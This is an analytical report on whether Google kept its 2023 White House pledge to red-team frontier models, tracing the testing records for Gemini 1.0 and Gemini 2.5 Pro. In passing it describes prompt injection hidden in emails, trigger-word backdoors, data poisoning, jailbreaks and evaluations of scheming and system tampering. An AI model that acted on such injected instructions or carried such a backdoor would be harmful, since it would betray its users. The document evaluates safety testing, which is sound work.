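# Whether Google kept its 2023 White House pledge to red-team AI models before release

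## What Google promised in July 2023

On July 21, 2023, Google and six other American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary promises to the White House about how they would develop artificial intelligence. In the first, Google agreed to have its own staff and outside experts red-team its most powerful new models, which means attacking or probing them as an adversary would to find harmful abilities and weaknesses. The sixth covers public reporting, including what the tests found. No law required the companies to keep these promises, which they meant to last until regulations on the same issues took effect.

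Whether Google kept its pledge depends a good deal on the exact wording. The White House's press summary is simpler than the text of the commitments and, in places, stricter.

### Red-teaming and the documents that report it

*Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, by two Google security managers (Fabian and Crisp, 2023), traces the term "red team" to American war games of the early 1960s, when a blue team defended the United States and a red team played the Soviet Union. Computer security teams later borrowed the practice, and a company's own hackers now attack its systems to see whether anyone notices. An attack on an AI model can be as simple as a line of text. In one of the paper's examples, an email filter uses a language model to catch fraud, and the attacker adds a paragraph in white letters, invisible to the recipient, telling the model to classify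 the message as legitimate.

Fabian and Crisp wrote that "red teaming" at Google generally means acting out a whole attack, with a specific goal in a specific scenario. Google staff tend to use "adversarial testing" for smaller jobs, such as hunting for single prompts that draw bad answers. The commitments use both terms without defining them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI launched five days after the pledge, uses "red teaming" for almost any structured probing of a model for harmful abilities or outputs, and concedes that the term is unclear. Its examples differ widely. In one, OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals, in fields from biological risk to law, to probe GPT-4. This was external red-teaming, meaning red-teaming by people outside the company, such as independent domain experts, specialist firms or a government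 institute. In another, Google DeepMind used a method that requires no outsiders. It had one language model write test questions for another, and roughly 500,000 of the questions drew offensive replies.

Companies report such work mainly in model cards and technical reports. A model card is a short document that a company publishes with a model, stating the model's uses, limits and safety results. A technical report is a longer paper on a model or model family, and Google has often published it after the model card. In the commitments, the companies used neither term and promised only "reports" and "transparency reports".

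### The first commitment, clause by clause

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the full text of the commitments. In the first, the companies promise "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security. A company that tests only with its own staff therefore only partly keeps this promise.

In the next, more demanding passage, the companies commit to developing a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime", drawing on independent domain experts, "for all major public releases of new models within scope". A regime is a standing system, so a single exercise before a single launch would not be enough. The word "all" means a company could not skip a model because the schedule is tight. Other words are looser. A company could say it is still "developing" the regime. "Drawing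 on" experts could mean anything from handing them the whole job to asking their advice, and nobody defined which releases count as "major".

In designing the regime, the companies also promise "significant attention" to five areas of risk:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model that makes weapons easier to develop or obtain;
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software;
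- system interaction and tool use, including the ability to control physical systems;
- self-replication, meaning a model's capacity to make copies of itself;
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

Strictly, this duty applies to the design of the testing regime, so a company could plan for all five areas, test a given model in three, and claim to have kept to the letter of the pledge. That would be a weak defence, since an area that testers never examine has hardly had significant attention. It would be weaker still for Google than for the eight companies that signed in September 2023. In their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the five areas apply only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", an exception that Google's version does not contain.

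The first commitment ends with a promise to disclose "red-teaming and safety procedures" in transparency reports. This promise covers how a company tests its models, while the results of those tests fall under the sixth commitment.

### Where "before release" comes from

In the first commitment, the companies promised a red-teaming regime "for" major public releases. They did not specify when the testing would happen, although people often describe the pledge as a promise to test models before release.

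The timing of the tests, before release, comes from the material around the commitment. In a preamble to the same document, the White House wrote that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe "before introducing them to ...", which means testing them internally and externally and publishing the results. The fact sheet from the same day, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), is firmer, saying that the companies promise "internal and external security testing" of their systems "before their release", carried out partly by independent experts. With the company leaders beside him, President Biden spoke of an obligation to make sure the technology is safe "before releasing it to the public", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration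 Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) repeats the fact sheet's sentence word for word for the eight companies that joined later.

Google's own statement, *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together*, was vaguer and did not mention testing before release. In it, Google endorsed the commitments, noted that it put its models through adversarial testing, and promised to join further red-teaming exercises, including one at the DEF CON hacker conference the following month.

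On any fair reading, Google's pledge includes testing before release. The phrase comes from the administration's fact sheet, not the numbered list that the companies agreed to, but Google welcomed the pledge that day in a post that did not dispute the White House's account of it. The numbered list also supports this reading. Under the sixth commitment, companies report on adversarial testing "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment", and it makes little sense to judge whether a model is fit to deploy after releasing it.

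The text of the pledge does not settle what counts as a release. Google often releases a preview or experimental version that the public can use before it declares the model generally available. The phrase "introducing them to the public" seems to cover a preview that anyone can open. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards*, by the law firm WilmerHale, paraphrases the same duty as safety before introduction "for broad use", which might not include a limited trial. Google could also argue that an experimental version is not a "major public release".

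### Which models the pledge covers

In the fact sheet, the companies promise to test "their AI systems", without limit. But in the full text, the commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 (Google's own), Amazon's Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of what a new model would have to beat.

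The word "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the clause covers every later model stronger than those on the list. If it refers to the day each new model appears, the clause covers a model only if it is stronger than every model already on the market.

Suppose Google releases a model called Heron in 2025 that beats GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 at nearly everything but is worse than the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the pledge covers any model more powerful than those available in July 2023, Google must put Heron through the full red-teaming regime and publish a report. If it covers only models more powerful than the best available at the time of release, Google has to do neither. Under this second reading, Google would have had to do both if it had released Heron a month earlier, before its rivals' new models came out. Its obligations would depend on other companies'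 launch dates, and any company willing to trail the leader could avoid the regime indefinitely.

That is a good reason to prefer the fixed bar. The list of names is another, since there would be little reason to name models if the bar moved. But the list follows an "e.g.", so it may only illustrate where the frontier stood that summer. The fixed bar also has the drawback of covering products that nobody would call frontier models, as small, cheap models overtake GPT-4.

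In July 2023 the two readings gave the same answer, so early readers did not have to choose between them. Tim Fist, a fellow at the think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security), came closest to the fixed bar, warning in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments would not cover systems only as capable as "today's best", which was GPT-4. The conduct of other signatories does little to show which reading is right. In an update for the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023, OpenAI described its red-teaming of the image generator DALL-E 3 as within the scope of its commitments, which fits either reading.

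For the September signatories, a model is instead in scope if it is more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". By that standard, Heron is in scope if it beats Google's previous best model, regardless of what OpenAI and Anthropic offer. A cheaper version of a stronger Google model would not be in scope. Google agreed to the July wording, so the September text does not bind it, but it suggests that the administration saw a problem in measuring every company against the industry leader. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 signatories on the pledge and drew on both wordings when they chose to judge each company by its flagship model.

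Google's flagship models are therefore the fairest test. A flagship that leads the whole industry is in scope under any reading of the clause. A model that is only Google's best is in scope under the fixed bar, and would also be under the September wording. The case for smaller models is weaker, but the heading of the first commitment refers to red-teaming "models or systems" with no mention of scope, so Google may have committed to some testing of them even where the full regime does not apply.

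### What the text leaves out

The pledge is vague about testing, although Biden called its commitments "concrete". WilmerHale noted that the companies had not agreed on common tests or benchmarks and that the pledge had no enforcement mechanism. Wang and colleagues found no criteria in it for deciding whether a company had done enough, and asked how much red-teaming the White House had wanted. A company could meet the pledge with ten hours of testing by one chemist or six months of testing by a team of forty. The pledge also doesn't define "independent", so it is unclear whether a contractor who depends on Google for work would qualify.

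Another gap is the access that testers get. An outsider who types questions into a finished chatbot will learn less about a model's underlying abilities than one who can use it with the safeguards off. The Frontier Model Forum describes how Anthropic gave biosecurity experts an interface without the monitoring on its public products, and how Microsoft tested GPT-4 first in raw form and then inside its Bing chatbot, where it found new risks. Google promised neither kind of access. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, asked whether outside experts would see the version about to be released or an earlier one that might still change in training. They also pointed out that the commitments don't oblige a company to act on what red-teamers find. A company could find something alarming and release the model anyway without breaking the first commitment.

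O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, reported for the Associated Press that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. According to Wang and colleagues, the White House created no mechanism to monitor the pledge. Fist, in the CNAS commentary, wanted a way for companies to prove compliance, because a company could meet a commitment on paper but fall well short of what is needed to reduce the risk.

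The loose drafting has some justification. The companies and the White House acknowledged in the text that red-teaming was an open area of science, and a fixed list of tests from July 2023 would have become outdated. But the loose wording also lets Google satisfy much of the first commitment with modest effort, and it leaves outsiders few grounds for calling that effort too small.

### Why a late report is a separate failing

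The sixth commitment is more exact. The companies promise to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include:

- the safety evaluations, with room to hold back details of dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish;
- significant limitations in performance;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
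- the results of the adversarial testing.

The pledge sets no deadline for publishing reports, but it does state their purpose, which is to help users understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use. A report published six weeks after launch fails to serve that purpose for the first six weeks. Google could reply that it never agreed to a date, but it would be using a gap in the wording to justify something that goes against the pledge's plain purpose.

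A late report shows little about whether Google kept the first commitment. Suppose Google and a group of outside biologists finish testing Heron in February, Google releases it in March, and the report comes out in May. Google has done the testing it promised but told the public too late. If Google instead publishes a full report on launch day, but the report describes two days of testing by Google employees alone, Google has reported on time but broken its promise to use outside experts.

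A missing report also hurts Google because it removes the main evidence that testing took place. It means Google has not disclosed its procedures, the only disclosure the first commitment requires. But it does not prove that nobody tested. As Wang and colleagues observe, public reporting is the only one of the eight commitments under which companies agreed to publish such information, so a company may have kept the others and have published no evidence of it.

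### Five questions for the evidence

The text yields five questions to put to each of Google's models, and the answers for a single model can differ.

1. Did Google's own staff red-team the model?
2. Did experts from outside Google red-team it as well, and what access did they have?
3. Did the testing cover all five areas of risk, including self-replication and tool use?
4. Did the testing take place before the public could use the model, counting previews and experimental releases?
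5. Did Google publish its procedures and results, and were they available when the model came out?

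## The first evidence, 2023 to 2024

Google already had a red team for AI when it made the pledge. On July 19, 2023, two days before the White House announcement, it published the paper by Fabian and Crisp on that team. Fabian and Crisp list six kinds of attack that they consider the most realistic:

- Prompt attacks: an attacker slips instructions into text that the model will read, as with the hidden paragraph in the fraudulent email.
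- Training data extraction: an attacker gets a model to repeat private details from its training data. Researchers had already recovered people's names, addresses and phone numbers this way, although the data mentioned them only once.
- Backdooring: someone with access to a model alters it so that a trigger word produces the output they want, or hides malicious code in the model's file.
- Adversarial examples: an attacker crafts an input that looks ordinary to a person but that a model misreads, such as a photograph of a dog that it labels a cat.
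- Data poisoning: an attacker plants material in the data that developers will use for training. Control of 0.01% of a dataset may be enough.
- Exfiltration: a thief steals the model, either by copying its file or by collecting enough of its answers to train a rival.

One of their examples is a model that grades school essays. A student finds that the developers forgot to restrict access to it, and adds a backdoor by training it a little further so that any essay containing the word "Serendipity" gets the best grade. The student could get the same result through data poisoning, by adding the word to all the best essays in the model's training data.

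All six attacks mainly harm the people who own or use the AI system, whereas the pledge is mostly about harm that a model could help someone do to the rest of the world. Fabian and Crisp do not discuss biological, chemical or radiological weapons, self-replication, or bias. They cover attacks on AI systems but not the use of AI to attack other software, which is what the pledge means by cyber capabilities. They come closest to the pledge's list on tool use, warning that an attack that is harmless in the laboratory can be catastrophic once the model is built into a product with access to sensitive data.

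The two security managers were writing about security, before the pledge existed, so it would be unfair to hold this against them. But they also name no Google model that the team attacked, and they describe the team's findings only in general terms. Their paper is good evidence that Google employed people to attack its AI systems, but it doesn't show what those people did before any particular release.

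### Google's account of its own progress

Google describes what it did next in *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*. The document is undated, but it refers to the White House meeting "in July" and does not mention Gemini, so Google probably wrote it in the autumn of 2023.

Google lists five things under the first commitment. It took part in a red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference, where more than 2,000 people tested leading language models. Alongside the conference, it invited 30 expert "Bug Hunters" to test its public AI offerings in more technical depth. It held an internal "Hack-AI-thon", where hundreds of specialists in security, trust and safety, and responsible AI produced over 2,600 safety-focused conversations with a model that Google does not name. It cites its AI Red Team, whose work it now says includes bias and other societal risks. It also mentions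 continuing adversarial testing for major product launches, with safety and fairness checks in several languages.

None of the five is a clear case of testing a new model before release. The bug hunters tested products that were already public. Google does not say whether the models at DEF CON or in the Hack-AI-thon were new. The testing for product launches comes closest, but Google gives no product, date or finding. It describes the aim as compliance with its content safety policies, which is a different aim from checking whether a model could help build a weapon.

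There is also little evidence of outside testing. Google deserves some credit for attending DEF CON, as it had promised in July. But the conference happens only once a year, and Google pledged to draw on independent experts for every major release.

The entry for the sixth commitment is even weaker. Google cites a midyear update on how it was applying its AI principles as its most recent example of public reporting. That update is about the company, so users would learn little from it about the limits of a particular model.

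### Gemini 1.0: the tests by Google's own staff

Gemini 1.0 was Google's first big test under the pledge. Google announced the family in December 2023 and immediately put the mid-sized model, Gemini Pro, into its Bard chatbot. It released the largest, Gemini Ultra, in February 2024 through a paid service called Gemini Advanced. Google reported record scores for Ultra on several benchmarks, so the pledge's scope clause is hard to read as excluding it.

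Most of the evidence comes from Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023), which the company later expanded. In the first version, Google devoted one short paragraph to outside testing, named the White House commitments, and promised more detail, much of which appears in the expanded version.

Google's red team attacked a saved version of Ultra from December 2023. Some testers played a determined amateur with several hours to spare but no advanced skill in coding or writing prompts. Others played experts able to retrain the model for their own purposes. Their targets overlapped heavily with the July list, including prompt injection, data poisoning and theft of the model. Early versions failed against simple attacks and gave helpful answers to requests about violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. Google then worked on these weaknesses in later versions. A second exercise covered stereotyping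 and hate speech, among other things. Testers found weaknesses in Ultra even when they did not push hard, and more when they did. Google wrote that it was still developing fixes.

Google also tested Gemini Advanced as a product. A group of 164 employees in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations, only about nine each. Tens of thousands of others tried the service in its first 14 hours of internal use. This kind of testing works well for finding common faults but poorly for finding out whether a model can help a terrorist.

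Google ran separate tests of dangerous capabilities. For biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it asked the models 50 adversarial questions in each field, and experts judged the answers for accuracy and for usefulness to a layperson. For chemical risks, it used more than 360 questions with fixed answers and no human raters. Google concluded that the models were unlikely to give out information that would lead to catastrophic harm. Fifty questions per field is a small sample for such a broad conclusion, although Google supplemented them with multiple-choice tests.

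In hacking exercises, Google gave the models a Bash shell, a command line for running programs. Ultra solved various entry-level challenges, but all the models did poorly on challenges that needed longer exploration and planning. Google also built agents, programs in which a model acts on its own over many steps, and tested them on tasks that would help a model acquire resources or improve itself. The agents were far from succeeding at most of these tasks. In another test, the models generally failed to identify chances to tamper with the computer systems around them without hints.

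Counting its tests for bias, Google did some work in all five of the pledge's risk areas and published findings, though often only a sentence or two for each. This is a fairly strong record on internal testing. The timing is also good for Ultra, since the red team tested a December checkpoint and the public got the model in February. The evidence is thinner for Pro. Google included Pro in most of its dangerous-capability tests but did not date them, and Pro was in Bard from the first day.

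### Who outside Google tested it

The expanded version of *Gemini* also has a section on outside testers. Google writes that in 2023 it began working with "a small set of independent external groups", chosen for their expertise in areas including autonomous replication, weapons, cyber capabilities and societal risks. It does not name them. The groups had several weeks to test a December 2023 checkpoint of Ultra, and they designed their own tests and wrote their reports independently of Google.

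They had black-box access, meaning they could question the model and read its answers but could not look inside it. They used a production-ready version that had already gone through safety training and had filters to block some harmful content, though groups working through the programming interface could turn some of the filters down or off. Google did not give them the model from before safety training.

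Google's reason was that the tests should reflect what an ordinary user would encounter. That is a sensible aim for part of the testing. But if a safety-trained model refuses a biologist's question about a pathogen, the biologist learns that the refusal works, not whether the model has the dangerous knowledge and would reveal it to someone who got around the refusal. This is a serious limit for the weapons and cyber risks near the top of the pledge's list.

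Three other groups tried Gemini Advanced. One was made up of 120 power users, "key influencers, and thought-leaders", and another of 50 power users whom Google found through a vendor. Neither sounds much like the independent domain experts in the pledge. The third group fits better, since its members had security backgrounds. Google recruited them through a partner agency, and they tried prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and attacks on the user interface.

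Google described these outsiders' methods and access at some length but did not publish what any of them found. It reported that an outside group spent weeks probing Ultra for weapons risks, but not whether the group was worried afterwards. The pledge lets companies withhold dangerous details, but a general summary seems unlikely to have been dangerous, especially since Google gave one for its own weapons tests. The section on outside testing also covers only Ultra and Gemini Advanced, so it offers no evidence that independent experts tested Pro before Google released it to Bard's users.

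Google did a little better with its next major model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, in 2024. That May, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman noted in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that Google had given the model to unnamed outside groups before deployment, again only in safety-trained form, and had published high-level results from their work. The groups could not fine-tune the model (train it further), for instance to remove its refusals. Stein-Perlman called the access minimal, but it was the only recent case he could find in public information of a lab giving a specialist evaluator access to a model before deployment.

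### The image failure of February 2024

Google's testing failed publicly later in the month that Ultra came out, when users asked the Gemini app for pictures of historical figures and it produced, among other things, racially diverse German soldiers of the Nazi era. Google suspended the app's ability to generate images of people, explaining that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had not allowed for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. Google co-founder Sergey Brin reportedly told developers the following month that the main cause was a lack of thorough testing.

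The app made its pictures with a separate image model, Imagen 2, and the safety tests in *Gemini* all concern text answers, so the failure does not contradict that report. It also does not prove that nobody red-teamed the image feature. Bias is one of the five risk areas, and Google had clearly thought about it, since the tuning that went wrong was meant to avoid a narrower bias. A tester who checked only whether the prompt "a doctor" produced a varied range of people would have passed the feature.

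The problem was the quality of the testing. Within weeks, ordinary users typing ordinary prompts found a fault that Google's testers had either missed or not thought worth fixing. The pledge is so vague about quality that even bad red-teaming can pass as keeping it. If the reports of Brin's remark are accurate, he admitted that at least one of Google's tests that winter was not good enough.

### The first reviews, July 2024

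On the pledge's first anniversary, two publications checked on the companies' progress. MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less on information sharing and public reporting. They note that the magazine worked from brief answers from the companies themselves.

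Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was harsher and called adherence "patchy". Stein-Perlman, interviewed by the newsletter, thought that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. His example for Google was its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws. It excluded jailbreaks and cases where someone gets a model to help with misuse, which are the faults that red-teamers look for. Bounties fall under the fourth commitment, so the exclusion did not breach the first, but it removed one way outsiders might have found faults that Google's own testing missed.

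Stein-Perlman also criticised Microsoft and Meta for apparently not testing whether their models could self-replicate. He did not say this of Google, which fits the agent tests on Gemini. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained to Transformer that the public knew neither the results of the companies' red-teaming nor exactly what they were testing for. That is about half right for Google, which had published the subjects of its tests and some internal results, but nothing from the outside groups for Ultra. The article's author disclosed having a partner at Google DeepMind, though the article is critical of the company.

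### A score of 76.7%

In 2025, Wang and colleagues published the most systematic assessment, which scored all 16 companies that had signed. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024, for evidence. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

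Google scored 23 out of 30 (76.7%), third behind OpenAI (83.3%) and Anthropic (80.0%). The average was 53.3%. On red-teaming, Google scored 67%, against an average of 35%, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got full marks.

The 67% score is less precise than it sounds because red-teaming has only three indicators. Google met two of them, internal and external testing. It missed the third, coverage of the risk areas, because Wang and colleagues found nothing in its report on the effects of system interaction and tool use. That judgment is debatable. Google had given its models a command line and tested whether they would tamper with the systems around them. Admittedly, a hacking exercise is a narrow test of tool use, and Google described no test of control over physical systems, which the pledge mentions. But the researchers gave Anthropic the same point, citing national security, weapons, and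 trust and safety in their justification without mentioning tool use.

Google also lost a point for reporting because it described outside testing without giving the results. That is correct for Gemini 1.0, but the researchers set out to judge each company's flagship model as of the end of 2024, and for this point they cited the Gemini 1.0 report, which was by then a year old. Google might have earned the point if they had used its report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which included high-level results from outside testers.

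Other judgments were generous to Google. Wang and colleagues required companies to report limitations specific to their own model, and denied Apple the point because the limitation it discussed was general. But they gave Google the point for a short passage on the weaknesses of language models in general at the end of the Gemini report. Google would score between 73% and 83% however these three decisions were made, so it would stay near the top.

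The external red-teaming point is the easiest to earn. The researchers gave it to Google for attending DEF CON and for working with outside groups on Gemini. Cohere, a smaller AI company, got the same point for DEF CON alone. Inflection and IBM both reported hiring outsiders to red-team their models, but got nothing because they had published too little about it. Google would probably have earned its point without DEF CON, but the score is the same for several weeks of expert testing as for a few days at a conference.

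A company that discloses nothing also scores zero, whatever it has done in private, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. This rule probably lowered Google's score most on security, where it lost points for publishing nothing about how it guards Gemini's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The rule matters less for red-teaming, because Google had published a good deal about it. The companies had also promised to report the results of adversarial testing, so a company that doesn't disclose them has failed to keep that promise.

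None of the 30 indicators covers dates, which is the larger problem for judging whether Google tested its models before release. A company could test a model after launch, or publish its safety report months late, without lowering its score.

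## Gemini 2.5 Pro: released before its safety report, 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 without publishing anything about safety testing. It promoted the model as its most capable yet and ahead of its rivals on common benchmarks, so the pledge covered the model on either reading of the scope clause. Over the next five months, journalists, a policy expert and 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its promises, and the company denied it.

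### Twelve weeks from release to report

- March 25: Google released the model as Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. Within days it had opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.
- April 2: A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that internal tests had come before the release and that a report was "forthcoming". The statement appeared a week later in Nolan and Kahn's *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025).
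- April 3: Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental". Doshi added that Google had already run safety tests.
- April 16: Google published a short model card, which did not mention outside testers.
- April 28: Google replaced it with a longer version that mentioned outside testers but did not name them.
- May 6: Google released an updated preview. Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, wrote that it was coming out a couple of weeks early so that developers could have it sooner.
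- June 17: Google completed its technical report, with the first account of what the outside testers had done.

Google's own documents confirm most of these dates. April 16 is on the cover of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), and June 17 is on the first page of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), although Fortune later dated that report to late June. The April 28 date comes from TIME and from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, the campaign group that published the lawmakers' letter. Google has since replaced that version with an updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated May 9. Fortune counted six pages in the first card and TIME counted eight. The card has a cover and seven numbered pages, the last nearly empty.

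Google's stated policy was to publish one technical report per model family, after general availability. The June report therefore also covers Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, even though Google had launched an experimental version of 2.0 Flash in December 2024.

### What Google's staff had tested

The spokesperson's statement to Fortune, which mentioned "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", was narrower than it sounds. Google uses "development evaluations" to mean tests done during training, mainly of how well a model follows content policies. "Assurance evaluations" are run before a release by staff outside the development team and cover areas such as child safety and bias.

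The Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's own set of rules, first published in May 2024, covers tests for the most serious risks. It sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards, and lower alert thresholds for early warning. The spokesperson did not say that Google had run these tests before the release.

In the April 16 card, Google listed the framework's tests among activities "held prior to release", but gave no results for them. By May 9 it had dropped the words "prior to release". That may have been routine editing, but Google also added a more revealing explanation, that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Under the framework, Google tests at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in ability. If one model stays below the alert thresholds, Google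 assumes that models developed before the next round will stay below the critical levels, so it can release them based on the earlier model's results.

This is a defensible way to manage risk, but the pledge called for red-teaming "for all major public releases". When Google tested 2.5 Pro, the model reached the alert threshold for help with serious cyberattacks, solving four of 12 hacking challenges designed for an experienced professional. Google judged the model still below the critical level and sped up its work on safeguards. Either Google knew of this warning when it released the model on March 25 and withheld it from the public for weeks, or it released the model before finishing an important test.

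The internal testing was broad by the time of the June report. Google used other Gemini models to attack 2.5 Pro automatically, and the attacks led it to violate the company's dangerous-content policy at a rate of 24.3%, down from 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In another test, an attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions telling Gemini to forward private data, such as a passport number. Depending on the method, the best attacks succeeded in 31% to 64% of 500 scenarios. This tested tool use, which Wang and colleagues had found missing from Google's earlier reporting. Self-replication is not one of the framework's four areas (weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and deception), and Google reported no test of whether 2.5 Pro could copy itself.

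Google's staff tested the model on chemical weapons using only multiple-choice questions and left open-ended questions to outside testers. This makes the date of the outside testing more important.

### What outsiders tested, and when

According to Google, independent groups had "a number of weeks" with 2.5 Pro on AI Studio, its website for developers. Google paid the groups, which chose their own methods and wrote their own reports. They had black-box access, and could turn the safety filters down or off to the extent that AI Studio allows, so their access seems to have been little better than an ordinary developer's. Google summarised their findings:

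- Deception and sabotage: one group gave the model goals that required it to scheme. It found the model about as capable of scheming as others it had tested, and not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm.
- Cyber: testers used simulated company networks, and found the model much more capable than Gemini 1.5 Pro.
- Chemical and biological: experts in biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers and used the model to plan a mission. It gave accurate detail in some scenarios, but its steps were too broad to enable a malicious actor.
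- Radiological and nuclear: the answers were accurate but lacked the technical detail needed to act on them.
- Societal: researchers looked at harm to democracy and at radicalisation. Google did not publish what they found.

This is far more than Google published about the outside tests of Gemini 1.0. But the groups tested Preview 05-06, a version of 2.5 Pro that Google released on May 6, six weeks after the public first got the model on March 25. Google gives no dates for the testing, but the groups are very unlikely to have had that version before March 25, even if they received it early. Google also wrote that the groups did not test the final version. No outside group had tested the cheaper Flash models, because the testing programme covers only the most capable models. The programme had covered 2.0 Pro, but the findings in the report are about 2.5 Pro.

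Other outsiders may have tested the model earlier, since Google mentions work on "early versions". In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI companies on disclosure, Google stated that outside groups get access "before the model is generally available". Any test before June, when 2.5 Pro became generally available, would fit that statement, even if no outsider had seen the model before March 25. The Stanford researchers gave Google zero on this point because it did not name the groups, and another zero because it did not disclose how many testers it had hired.

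### The British government's testers

Google has made seemingly conflicting statements about UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Nolan and Kahn reported in April that Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini, but would not say whether the British institute or its American counterpart had received 2.5 Pro. In late August, Google told Fortune that the institute and other outside testers check its models for safety, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It gave TIME the same statement, but also said that it had shared 2.5 Pro with the institute only after March 25.

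It is possible that the institute received earlier models, did not have 2.5 Pro before its launch, and tested it within the next five months. Google described the checks as "part of our development process" and considered the model to be in development until June, so a test in May would fit that description. But most people who read only the statement to Fortune would assume the institute had tested the model before the public could use it.

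Google also gave TIME the names of three outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. No source dates their work, and Google's comments to TIME about timing concerned only the institute, so one of the three may have tested the model before March 25. But Google never said that any of them had, though it could have answered its critics by doing so. Its silence is weak evidence that none did, since companies are often discreet about their contractors, but the version number in the technical report supports the same conclusion.

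The White House pledge did not require Google to use a government tester. Testing by Apollo Research would have counted just as much as testing by UK AISI, provided it took place before release.

### The charges and Google's answers

Days after the release, the newsletter Transformer called it "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and accused Google of breaking its White House promise to publish safety reports. Transformer argued that without a model card, nobody outside the company could know whether Google had run any safety tests. Google had not replied by the time of publication. Fortune made a similar charge two weeks later, calling the missing report an "apparent violation", and printed Google's statement that it had tested the model internally before release. That statement answers the suspicion that Google had run no tests, but not the complaint about the missing report.

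Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, remained critical after Google published the first model card, calling it "meager", according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Because the card contained no results from red-teaming for risks such as bioweapon instructions, he suspected that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before the release and still hadn't. He said Google might instead have finished the tests but now be withholding results until a model's full release. Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

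The later documents partly support both of Bankston's explanations. The outside testing Google describes was not finished in April, because the groups tested a version that did not come out until May. Google also held back its full technical report until general availability, as a matter of policy.

Other companies also published late. According to TIME, OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool in February 2025, as long as Google took to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. TIME also reported that by late August, xAI had not published a safety report for Grok 4, which it released in July.

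### Was it a "major public release"?

Google's best defence is that the March version was an experiment. Doshi said that Google gives such versions a limited release, gathers feedback and improves the model before the production launch. On that view, the June release is the one that counts. By then outside groups had spent weeks testing a recent version, so Google had roughly kept the first commitment, although the groups never saw the final model.

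But Google gave the model to all of its free users within days, and wrote on X that it wanted its most intelligent model in "more people's hands asap". A release on that scale is public, and it was also major because the model was Google's best. By the standard of the White House's preamble, too, Google introduced the model to the public in March. The model already did about as well on Google's hacking tests as the version that followed in May, and anyone who wanted help with a cyberattack could have used it just as easily.

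The defence would have worked if the release had been a real trial. If Google had given 2.5 Pro to a few hundred selected testers in March and opened it to everyone in June, few people would have objected to the missing model card.

### The lawmakers' letter and the Seoul commitments

On August 29, 2025, PauseAI's British branch published an open letter in which 60 parliamentarians, among them the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". Their case rests on a different promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. (TIME and Fortune, in their articles on the letter, both misdate the summit to February.)

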